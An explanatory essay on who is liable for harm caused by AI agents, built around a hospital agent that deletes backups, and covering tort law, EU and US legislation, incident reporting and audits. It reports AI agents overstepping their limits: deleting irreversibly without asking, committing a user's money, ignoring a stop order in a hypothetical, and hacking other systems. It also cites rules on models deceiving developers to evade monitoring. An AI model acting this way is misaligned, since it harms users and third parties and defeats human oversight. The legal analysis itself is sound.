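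The developer has two other duties even if it is not to blame. It owes the hospital and the patient an explanation, for Kiener's reasons, and it has to help repair the damage, which includes correcting the model and warning every other hospital that uses it. Compensation is a poor substitute for either duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a company that can easily afford to pay may have little reason to change what it does.

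Once the hospital reports the deletion, the developer knows that its agent can mistake backups for duplicates. If the same agent wipes another hospital's backups a month later, the developer can no longer say that nobody predicted it.

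## How does the law decide who pays for harm done by an AI system?

The patient who received the wrong drug will want compensation, whether or not anyone is morally to blame. Under American law she can sue the developer on three grounds. She can argue that it was careless (negligence), that it supplied a defective product (product liability), or that its activity is so dangerous that it should pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was (strict liability for abnormally dangerous activity). All three belong to tort law, which lets people sue over injuries even when they have no contract with whoever caused them.

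American policy now relies heavily on these routes. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and David Sacks, who was previously President Trump's AI czar, both expect the liability law already in force to do more for safety than new rules would. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, finds few precedents on who pays when an agent causes harm on its own, or on how careful its developer has to be.

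### Negligence

To win in negligence, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her an injury the law compensates. She must show that her claim is more likely true than not (Choi, 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*). Duty is rarely hard to prove, because modern courts recognise a general duty not to create unreasonable risks to others. The patient's injury is also plainly one the law compensates. The hospital has a weaker claim for its cancelled operations, since courts often refuse negligence claims for purely economic loss and leave them to contract law, and its contract with the developer may well disclaim responsibility.

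The standard of care is what a reasonably prudent developer would have done. A company can't excuse itself by saying it had never heard of a common testing method or that its competitors are just as careless, but it isn't expected to have adopted research published last month. American judges sometimes express the test as a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Omitting a precaution is careless if the precaution's burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the loss (L), or B < P × L. If a $20,000 test would have prevented a 1% chance of a $5 million loss, the expected loss is $50,000, which is more than the test costs, so the company should have run it.

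P, the probability of harm, is hard to estimate for a learning system. The developer may have only a rough idea of how often its agent deletes the wrong files, and no idea of the probability of behaviour it has never seen. Choi adds that long efforts to define reasonable software development have failed to produce agreement, and that the US government acknowledges in its framework for managing AI risk that there is no consensus on how to measure that risk. He thinks AI developers might find it easier to agree, because few companies build these systems and they use similar methods.

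In the meantime, Choi suggests judging AI developers as courts judge doctors, by whether they departed from an established practice in their field. This would leave room for different approaches, but a whole profession can be too relaxed, which is the same weakness Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see in letting engineers set their own standard. Choi answers that experts would at least have to describe the custom in court, and that some practices are unacceptable whatever the experts think.

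Causation is hard to prove, even though nobody doubts that the agent deleted the records. The patient has to show that she would not have been harmed if the developer had taken more care. If she complains that the developer tested too little, it can reply that more testing would not have revealed the fault, or that retraining would have replaced it with a different one. She would struggle to disprove this because chance affects training so much. She would have a stronger case if she complained about a missing safeguard outside the model, such as an ordinary program that blocks the deletion of backups until a person approves it, because an expert can say with some confidence what that program would have done on the night.

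Other victims may not know that they have a claim. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that the thief used AI, let alone which company's system it was.

### How much must the developer have foreseen?

Even a careless defendant escapes liability if the injury was too remote or unforeseeable, a limit that lawyers call proximate cause. Courts usually don't require the developer to have foreseen exactly what happened. If they did, most claims about learning systems would fail. According to Choi, the precise way the injury happened doesn't matter as long as the developer should have foreseen the general nature of the harm. By that test, the loss of the hospital's files was foreseeable.

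Choi is unconvinced by the argument that a model breaks the chain of causation by acting on its own. If its behaviour was that unpredictable, the developer was probably at fault for releasing it without proper controls. Philosophers make a similar point about the decision to release. California has since put part of this reasoning into a statute, AB 316. Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI* that nobody who developed, modified or used an AI system can now plead the system's autonomy as a defence in itself.

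The result of the foreseeability test still depends on how someone describes the harm. Almost any harm is foreseeable if described as "harm from a faulty agent", but almost none is if described as narrowly as "an allergic reaction after an agent misjudged a backup". Yao discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior that courts should ask whether alignment failures as a class are foreseeable, meaning all the cases in which a system does something its makers did not want. They certainly are, but a test that general would exclude hardly anything. It seems more sensible to ask whether the system's task and permissions suggest that kind of accident. Courts are free to describe the harm more broadly or narrowly, however, and van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair.

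Foreseeability becomes more contentious when another person's actions contribute to the harm. A developer that leaves out safeguards against malicious users may be liable for what those users do, and AI companies have warned about misuse so publicly that they can hardly call it unforeseeable. Yet some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims about foreseeable misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues think American states could differ over AI in the same way. Choi thinks developers have a stronger defense if someone else retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently.

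A developer could also take every reasonable precaution and still release an agent that deletes backups. The patient would then lose a negligence claim. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties.

### Product liability

In product liability cases, courts focus on the product rather than the company's conduct. In American law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its design, such as a cracked bottle, and the maker pays for the harm even if its factory was well run. This rule is of little use against a trained model, because every copy is identical and nobody specified what the model should do with a hospital's backups.

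The patient could claim instead that the design was defective. In many states she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided her injury, so she would again have to prove what a differently trained model would have done. Or she could claim that the developer gave too little warning. The developer might reply that it had told every customer that agents can behave unpredictably, though that warning would be more useful to its defense than it had been to the hospital. Under either claim, the court would have to consider what was reasonable, and van der Merwe and colleagues and Choi agree that product liability is less strict than its reputation suggests.

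Until recently, software's status as a product was also doubtful. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on the question, and the most common answer was that software was not a product unless it was part of a physical object. Choi pointed out that teams of people continually manage AI systems behind the scenes, which makes the systems look more like services. A federal court in Florida has since taken a different view.

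### American courts and chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her fourteen-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 the court let most of her claims proceed. It held that the app could be a product because her claims concerned defects in its design, not the ideas it expressed, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains. At that stage a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the design was defective or that it caused the death. No jury will decide those questions, because the company agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. Most viable tort claims settle, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, which is one reason the law develops slowly.

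Other parents soon followed Garcia's example. *US bill aims to establish that product liability law covers AI systems* (Whitford, 2025) reports a growing number of product liability claims against Character Technologies and OpenAI. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in a California state court in August 2025 after the suicide of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam. They claim defective design, failure to warn and negligence, and allege that OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI will find it hard to call the danger unforeseeable. The company replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged Adam to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use. The case had not reached trial by the end of 2025.

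Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, as Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. A state that sues over misleading claims does not usually have to prove that a particular conversation led to a particular death, so it can avoid the hardest part of the parents' case. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. The states' suits are less than two months old and at an early stage. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

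The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide and make developers liable for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* adds that a deployer would count as a developer if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes what is probably the most important provision for learning systems. A court could infer a design defect without proof of a specific fault if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from a defect and other causes were not solely responsible. The patient would have to persuade the court that agents without a defect don't normally destroy backups, but she wouldn't have to explain why the model mistook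 backups for duplicates.

The AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025). Its supporters stress that it prescribes no particular safety steps, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* says leaves companies free to innovate. But developers would also have no list of steps they could use to check whether they had done enough.

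### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has gone further than the Florida court. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and expressly covers software. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December, so models already on sale by then remain under the old law. The preamble, in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), names AI systems as an example of software, treats their providers as manufacturers, and includes software that customers use only through the cloud.

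A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. A developer therefore cannot rely only on how well its system behaved when it was sold.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, and the cause is within its control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Matthias's argument was strongest for systems that change after release, but under this rule the developer of such a system often has to pay for harm that results from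 those changes. If somebody else substantially modifies the product outside the developer's control and puts it back into use, that person counts as its manufacturer.

The rules on evidence may help victims more than the definition of a defect. Once a claimant has shown that her case is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. Courts must also make the following presumptions, unless the developer disproves them.

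| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
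| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The presumption for excessively difficult cases suits learning systems best. The patient could argue that nobody can trace the deletion through a neural network, and the judge would then ask only whether a defect was likely. This makes the standard of proof much lower in a country such as Germany, where a claimant normally has to convince the judge fully.

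The developer's best defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence resembles the responsibility gap but is narrower, because it depends on what science made it possible to discover rather than on what the developer knew. If the developer keeps control of the product, a discovery made after its release can also count against the developer.

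As with foreseeability, much will depend on how courts describe the defect. If they describe it as a tendency to delete files that the agent should have kept, a trial run on a copy of the database might well have revealed it. With a description this broad, the defence will rarely work for known kinds of failure, though it would still protect the developer of a system that failed in a new way. Member states may abolish the defence for particular categories of product.

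Under the directive, the patient in the hospital accident can claim for her injury. The developer can't reduce her compensation by arguing that a doctor should have asked about allergies or that the hospital gave the agent too much freedom, because the acts of third parties don't count against the victim. But the hospital can claim nothing, because only natural persons have rights under the directive and it does not cover the destruction of data used for professional purposes. Oddly, this means nobody can recover the value of the database, even though its loss started the accident.

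The directive also excludes purely economic loss, breaches of privacy, discrimination, and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Nor does the European Union regard information as a product. This could matter for chatbots, because a developer may argue that harmful advice is only information, while the victim will say that the software producing it was defective. The Florida court relied on much the same distinction in Garcia's case.

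The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled some of these gaps. It concerned fault-based claims under national law, which can cover a company's losses or discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Critics had also thought the proposal unnecessary alongside the new product directive and the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on developers before any harm occurs, but it overlapped with those laws only partly. The hospital now has to rely on ordinary national law, without any of the presumptions that help the patient.

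### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activity

The usual example of this kind of strict liability is storing explosives in a town. To hold an AI developer liable in the same way, a claimant must show that the developer's activity was abnormally dangerous and that it caused her harm. Judges consider how large the risks are, how far reasonable care can reduce them, how common the activity is and how much society gains from it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing the most advanced models could conceivably qualify, because only a few companies do it and the risks may be unusually large.

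Unpredictability weakens the patient's case in negligence, but it helps her argue for strict liability, which applies to abnormally dangerous activities. If the developer insists that no amount of care could have prevented the deletion, it comes closer to describing such an activity. Even so, a program that tidies hospital files is unlikely to qualify, since most of its mistakes would be minor and its benefits are obvious. Courts are also reluctant to classify new activities as abnormally dangerous, and they tend not to apply the rule to manufacturers that have already sold the dangerous object. This last objection seems weaker when a model runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer never gives up possession of it.

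Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a leading advocate of extending strict liability to AI, set out his case in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the developer failed to take a particular precaution. It seldom asks whether the developer should have built or released the system at all, although this may be the most important decision if no known precaution would make the system safe. Under strict liability, the developer has to pay for all the harm it causes, so it has a reason to reconsider the release and to look for precautions that no court would have known to demand. For the largest risks, Weil would add punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

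Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for changes to make companies answer for what their systems do. He worries that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Choi prefers negligence. He argues that strict liability works well if developers know better than anyone else how to reduce the harm and only need a reason to do it. If they don't know how to reduce it at a sensible cost, strict liability merely penalises them. He also fears excessive liability unrelated to fault, and notes that American courts have tended to retreat from strict liability towards negligence.

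But a penalty can be useful even if the developer doesn't know how to make its system safe, because it can still delay release. Choi accepts that strict liability is the right policy for people who think AI isn't ready for public release. This concedes a good deal to Weil, since people disagree about whether the most powerful systems are ready.

### Two proposals from autumn 2026

The Institute for Law & AI told US senators that judges may respond slowly because they can decide only the cases that reach them, and that existing law could penalise the wrong people and leave victims without compensation. In October 2026 Congress had two new proposals before it, one based on strict liability and the other on fault.

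Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that third parties would also find it easier to sue developers. That would help the patient, who never used the agent and had no contract with its developer. She would also no longer have to work out what a careful company would have done, though presumably she would still have to prove that the agent caused her injury. Choi's objections to strict liability apply to this draft as much as to Weil's proposal.

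The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts by itself. After AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under the statute at all. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Liability could be civil or criminal and would extend to those who operate the agents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Senators who favour this approach argue that it would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue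 Hacks*).

The bill depends on whether the limits were reasonable, so most of the difficulties of negligence would return. Someone would have to decide what limits a reasonable developer sets on a skill that companies also use to find flaws in their own systems. The bill would probably not help the hospital or its patient, because the agent had permission to delete files and did not hack into anything. Neither proposal is law. If they don't pass before a new Congress meets in January 2027, they will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

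### Dividing liability by who did the planning

These rules give little guidance on how to divide the cost when both the developer and the user contributed to an accident. Yao suggests dividing it according to how the user and the AI system shared the planning. The idea draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's analysis of joint action, in which people have plans that fit together and respond to each other as they carry them out. Yao claims that users often behave as though AI systems share plans with them, whether or not the systems really do, and that courts already have rules for people who work together.

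If a person directs every step, the system is a tool and ordinary product liability applies. If a person sets the goal and an agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. A client is generally not liable for methods a contractor chose, so responsibility tends to fall on the company that built or supplied the agent without limiting what it could do.

Sometimes the system gives advice and a person acts on it, as when two New York lawyers filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Blame then depends on whether the system made its uncertainty clear and whether the person checked. An agent may also drop the user's goal and pursue a different one. Yao compares this to what lawyers call a "frolic", in which an employee abandons the job for private business and the employer is no longer liable. By this analogy, the user would owe nothing, and the developer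 would be strictly liable for a defective design.

One of Yao's examples comes from a March 2026 news report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The sponsorship was a way to reach his goal, so Yao treats it as a contractor's choice of method. The developer or supplier may be liable if the agent could make such a commitment with no spending cap and without asking for confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given it general authority to spend his money.

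To classify an accident, a court would use the agent's log and ask four questions about the step that did the harm:

1. Did a person set the overall goal?
2. Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk line without asking, for example by doing something irreversible or something that affects outsiders?

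In the hospital's case, the answer to all four questions is yes. The hospital asked the agent to clear duplicates, the agent deleted the backups by mistake while trying to do that, and it had permission to delete. But it took an irreversible step without asking anyone. Yao's approach would therefore place liability on the developer, or on whoever else left out the request for confirmation, and the hospital would bear part of the cost if it had knowingly switched such requests off. This approach is attractive because it only requires the developer to have known that deletion is irreversible, and doesn't require anyone to have predicted how the model would classify a backup.

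The legal analogies are less convincing. A client can escape liability for a contractor's mistakes partly because the victim can sue the contractor, and the victim of an employee's frolic (a departure from the job for personal reasons) can sue the employee. An AI agent has no money and no legal standing, so Yao needs a separate reason to make the developer pay. Yao's reason is that a safeguard was missing, but the patient could already argue that this was a design defect. Yao also acknowledges that users may become used to confirmation requests and approve them without thinking, and that nobody has yet compared the framework with court decisions.

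The patient's case depends on the agent's log, which usually belongs to the company most likely to be liable. Yao would let courts hold a missing or selective log against whoever controlled it, and treat poor record-keeping as evidence of a defective design. This would give developers a reason to keep good logs, but if they don't, the patient still won't find out what the agent did.

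## What must developers do before any harm occurs?

A legislature has to require logs and test results in advance if the hospital's investigators are to have them the morning after the deletion. A court can hold missing logs against a developer, but it can't create them. The European Union's AI Act does require such records, and California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws. The United States has no comparable federal law, and the White House relies on an agreement that six companies signed voluntarily.

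### Which duties apply today

The AI Act (2024) has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it is intended for a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, credit, education or policing, or if it is a safety part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The developer of a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, has extra duties if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

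The American laws cover only "frontier" models, which took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California and New York laws now have "largely identical scope", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, and Illinois uses the same thresholds. Computing power is easy to measure but an imperfect guide to danger. An equally capable model trained with less computing power can fall outside all three laws.

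Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It did so partly because companies were still waiting for technical standards to help them apply the requirements (Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The Omnibus delayed these duties but gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

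In the United States, only California's law, SB 53, is in force. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the March 2026 amendment brought it close to California's law (IAPP's *The new frontier*). Illinois enacted its own law in July 2026, with duties that start in two stages (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

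| Rules | In force in December 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Documentation; for systemic-risk models also testing, security and incident reports. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 | August 2027 for models released before August 2025 |
| EU, high-risk systems | None of the duties described below | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for those built into products |
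| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports, whistleblower protection | |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nothing | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Nothing | January 2027 for transparency and incident reports, whistleblower protection and registration with the state; January 2028 for the safety framework and audit |

The hospital's agent would probably not be high-risk under the EU's rules, even though a hospital uses it, because tidying files is not on the EU's list of sensitive uses. The company that trained the underlying model would still have duties in the EU and the three states if the model is large enough, but those duties mostly concern much bigger disasters than one hospital's lost records.

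### Documentation

The developer of a general-purpose model must write down how it designed, trained and tested the model, where the training data came from and how much computing power it used. The AI Office can demand this file. The developer must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the training data. For a high-risk system, the provider (the Act's word for the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) will have to complete the technical file before sale, keep it for ten years and give it to a national authority on request.

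The state laws rely mainly on documents that developers publish on their websites. The most important is a safety framework, the developer's plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects that the plan must cover, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from theft. The developer must review the plan every year, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

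The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. Much of the report is basic information, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

No official has to approve any of these documents. California's law is "very light-touch", in the words of a committee analysis from the California Assembly, and much narrower than a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. But a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks either rule.

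This makes a company's promises enforceable, but it also lets the company write the standard it must meet. A developer that promises "appropriate" testing takes less legal risk than one that promises ten thousand trials with access to real files, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

The maximum fines are much higher in the EU than in California, New York or Illinois. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $600 million. The same ceiling will apply to most breaches of the high-risk rules. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation but allow up to $3 million for later ones.

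### Risk assessment and testing

Developers of systemic-risk models in the EU must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. They must then reduce the risks they find. The AI Office can check the results by demanding information and by testing the model itself or appointing experts to do so. It can also require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

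Many of the details are in the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to send the AI Office a risk report on each systemic-risk model. A company that hasn't signed has the same legal duties but must show another way that it meets them.

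For high-risk systems, the provider will have to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and test the system against measures and thresholds that it chose beforehand. It must repeat this work throughout the system's life. (Whether a list of foreseeable risks can protect anyone from behaviour that nobody foresaw is a separate problem.)

The state laws leave more to the developer, which sets its own danger thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses one. They also cover only catastrophic risk. The Illinois law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human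 oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Under this law, a developer would have to assess a model's tendency to delete backups only if it could cause harm on that scale.

Companies often use their most capable models internally for months before selling them, and a transparency report is due only on release. California and Illinois therefore require large developers to send a state agency confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can propose another reasonable schedule.

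None of the three states requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment removed the ban. If a developer's assessment shows a serious danger and its framework doesn't require it to stop, these laws alone would not prevent the release.

### Logging and human oversight

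The patient's lawyers would most want a log of what the agent did, but current law helps them least in getting one. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the authorities can ask for them. But these duties don't begin until December 2027, and they probably won't apply to the hospital's agent even then.

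None of the three American laws imposes a general duty to log what a model does for a customer. Under Illinois's record-keeping rules, a developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the full version for five years. Developers must also keep each audit report for as long as they offer a frontier model, plus five years.

Human oversight is also mainly a European duty. The provider of a high-risk system will have to design it so that the person in charge can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override it and stop it. The deployer must then choose someone with the competence, training and authority to do this. This second requirement helps keep the nearest operator from becoming a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. A technician with a stop button can do little to prevent harm if she doesn't know what the agent is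 about to delete, or if her manager has told her not to interrupt it.

Illinois will require a developer's framework to explain how the developer manages the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight. But the law doesn't give a customer such as the hospital the right to a stop button or a confirmation request.

### Incident reporting

All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents". The Illinois law recognises four kinds:

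1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

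Only the fourth kind covers a near miss. Under this definition, a developer has no duty to report the theft of a powerful model's weights if nobody has been hurt yet, even though the authorities could still respond.

The report must give the event's date, explain why the event qualifies and describe it in "a short and plain statement". The state emergency agency and the attorney general must review the report, but the law does not expressly let them demand logs or question engineers. A large developer that fails to report can face the fines described above. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the clause on fines mentions only large ones.

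Other users may learn little from these reports. The Illinois General Assembly exempted them from freedom of information requests, and the agency will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting by January 2029. Another hospital could therefore run the same agent for more than a year after the first report without hearing about the fault from the state.

The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, to include death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer of a systemic-risk model must tell the AI Office about such an incident "without undue delay" and describe possible ways to correct the problem. The provider of a high-risk system will also have to investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could hide the cause. This last rule would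 help the hospital, because a developer's first instinct may be to retrain the model.

### Day 0

Suppose the hospital's accident had been worse. The agent kept deleting records after a technician ordered it to stop, and a patient died as a result. The developer learns of this on day 0. It is a large company that sells the same agent to other hospitals in Europe and the United States. Its model is above every threshold, and the company has signed the EU's code of practice.

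| Deadline | Who receives the report | What the developer owes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | A police, public safety or other suitable authority | Disclosure of the incident, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California now; Illinois from January 2027 |
| 72 hours | Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | The date, the reasons it qualifies and a short description | From January 2027 |
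| 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | A similar report | From January 2027 |
| 10 days | The EU's AI Office | A first report on a death; the Act itself requires it "without undue delay" | Now, with the 10-day limit for signatories of the code |
| 10 days | A national authority in the EU | A report on a death, if the system is high-risk | From December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into products |
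| 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | The date, the reasons it qualifies and a short description | Now |

The 24-hour deadline depends on what the developer knows about the other hospitals. If their agents are still running and could ignore a stop command in the same way, the developer would find it hard to deny an imminent risk. The 72-hour deadline in Illinois starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. A developer could delay the start of this deadline by investigating slowly, but it would risk a dispute about what it already knew.

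After the first report, signatories of the EU code must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The state laws allow a developer to correct or add to its report but don't require a full explanation of the cause.

In the original accident, nobody ordered the agent to stop, it had permission to delete files, and the patient survived. Her injury was probably serious enough to count in the EU. In the American states, the developer could argue that it hadn't lost control of the model, a phrase the Illinois law doesn't define, and might conclude that it didn't have to report the accident.

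None of the deadlines in the table requires the developer to inform the dead patient's family or the other hospitals. The AI Act requires a provider to warn deployers when it corrects or withdraws a high-risk system that breaks the rules, but that requirement also does not apply until December 2027.

### Whistleblower protection

Officials who receive only a company's own reports have to rely on its honesty, so most of these laws also protect employees who report problems. In California and Illinois, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. A director accused in a report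 does not get to see that report.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that the agent deletes backups would not qualify, and the danger might not be catastrophic enough either. She would have to rely on more general employment law, which the Illinois act leaves in place. New York's frontier law has no equivalent protection, which is one of its remaining differences from California's.

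In California, employees can sue a developer that retaliates and can recover their legal fees if they win. In Illinois, retaliation is not among the breaches for which the attorney general can seek the fines described above, so an employee would probably have to use the state's older Whistleblower Act.

EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and the danger they report doesn't have to be catastrophic. An authority that receives a report must generally acknowledge it within seven days and respond on the substance within three months. National law sets the penalties for retaliation.

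### Outside assessment

California and New York don't require developers to undergo independent audits, although the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes their approach as "trust but verify". Illinois will be the first state to require them, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

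The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, although the company can require her to read them on its premises without taking notes. Her report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish the report and send it to the state, but it may first remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security. The Illinois General Assembly gave officials a right to see the report on request, but only with the same kinds of redaction.

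The auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its framework and the other rules on disclosure. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework can therefore receive a favorable audit. The auditor may recommend better procedures but can't block a release.

Under EU rules, providers of most stand-alone high-risk AI systems will check their own compliance and sign a declaration. The GW Regulatory Studies Center contrasts this approach with mandatory outside assessment. Independent bodies will examine some biometric systems and many AI systems inside regulated products. For systemic-risk models, signatories to the code of practice should generally use independent evaluators, but there are exceptions, for example if they can't find a qualified one.

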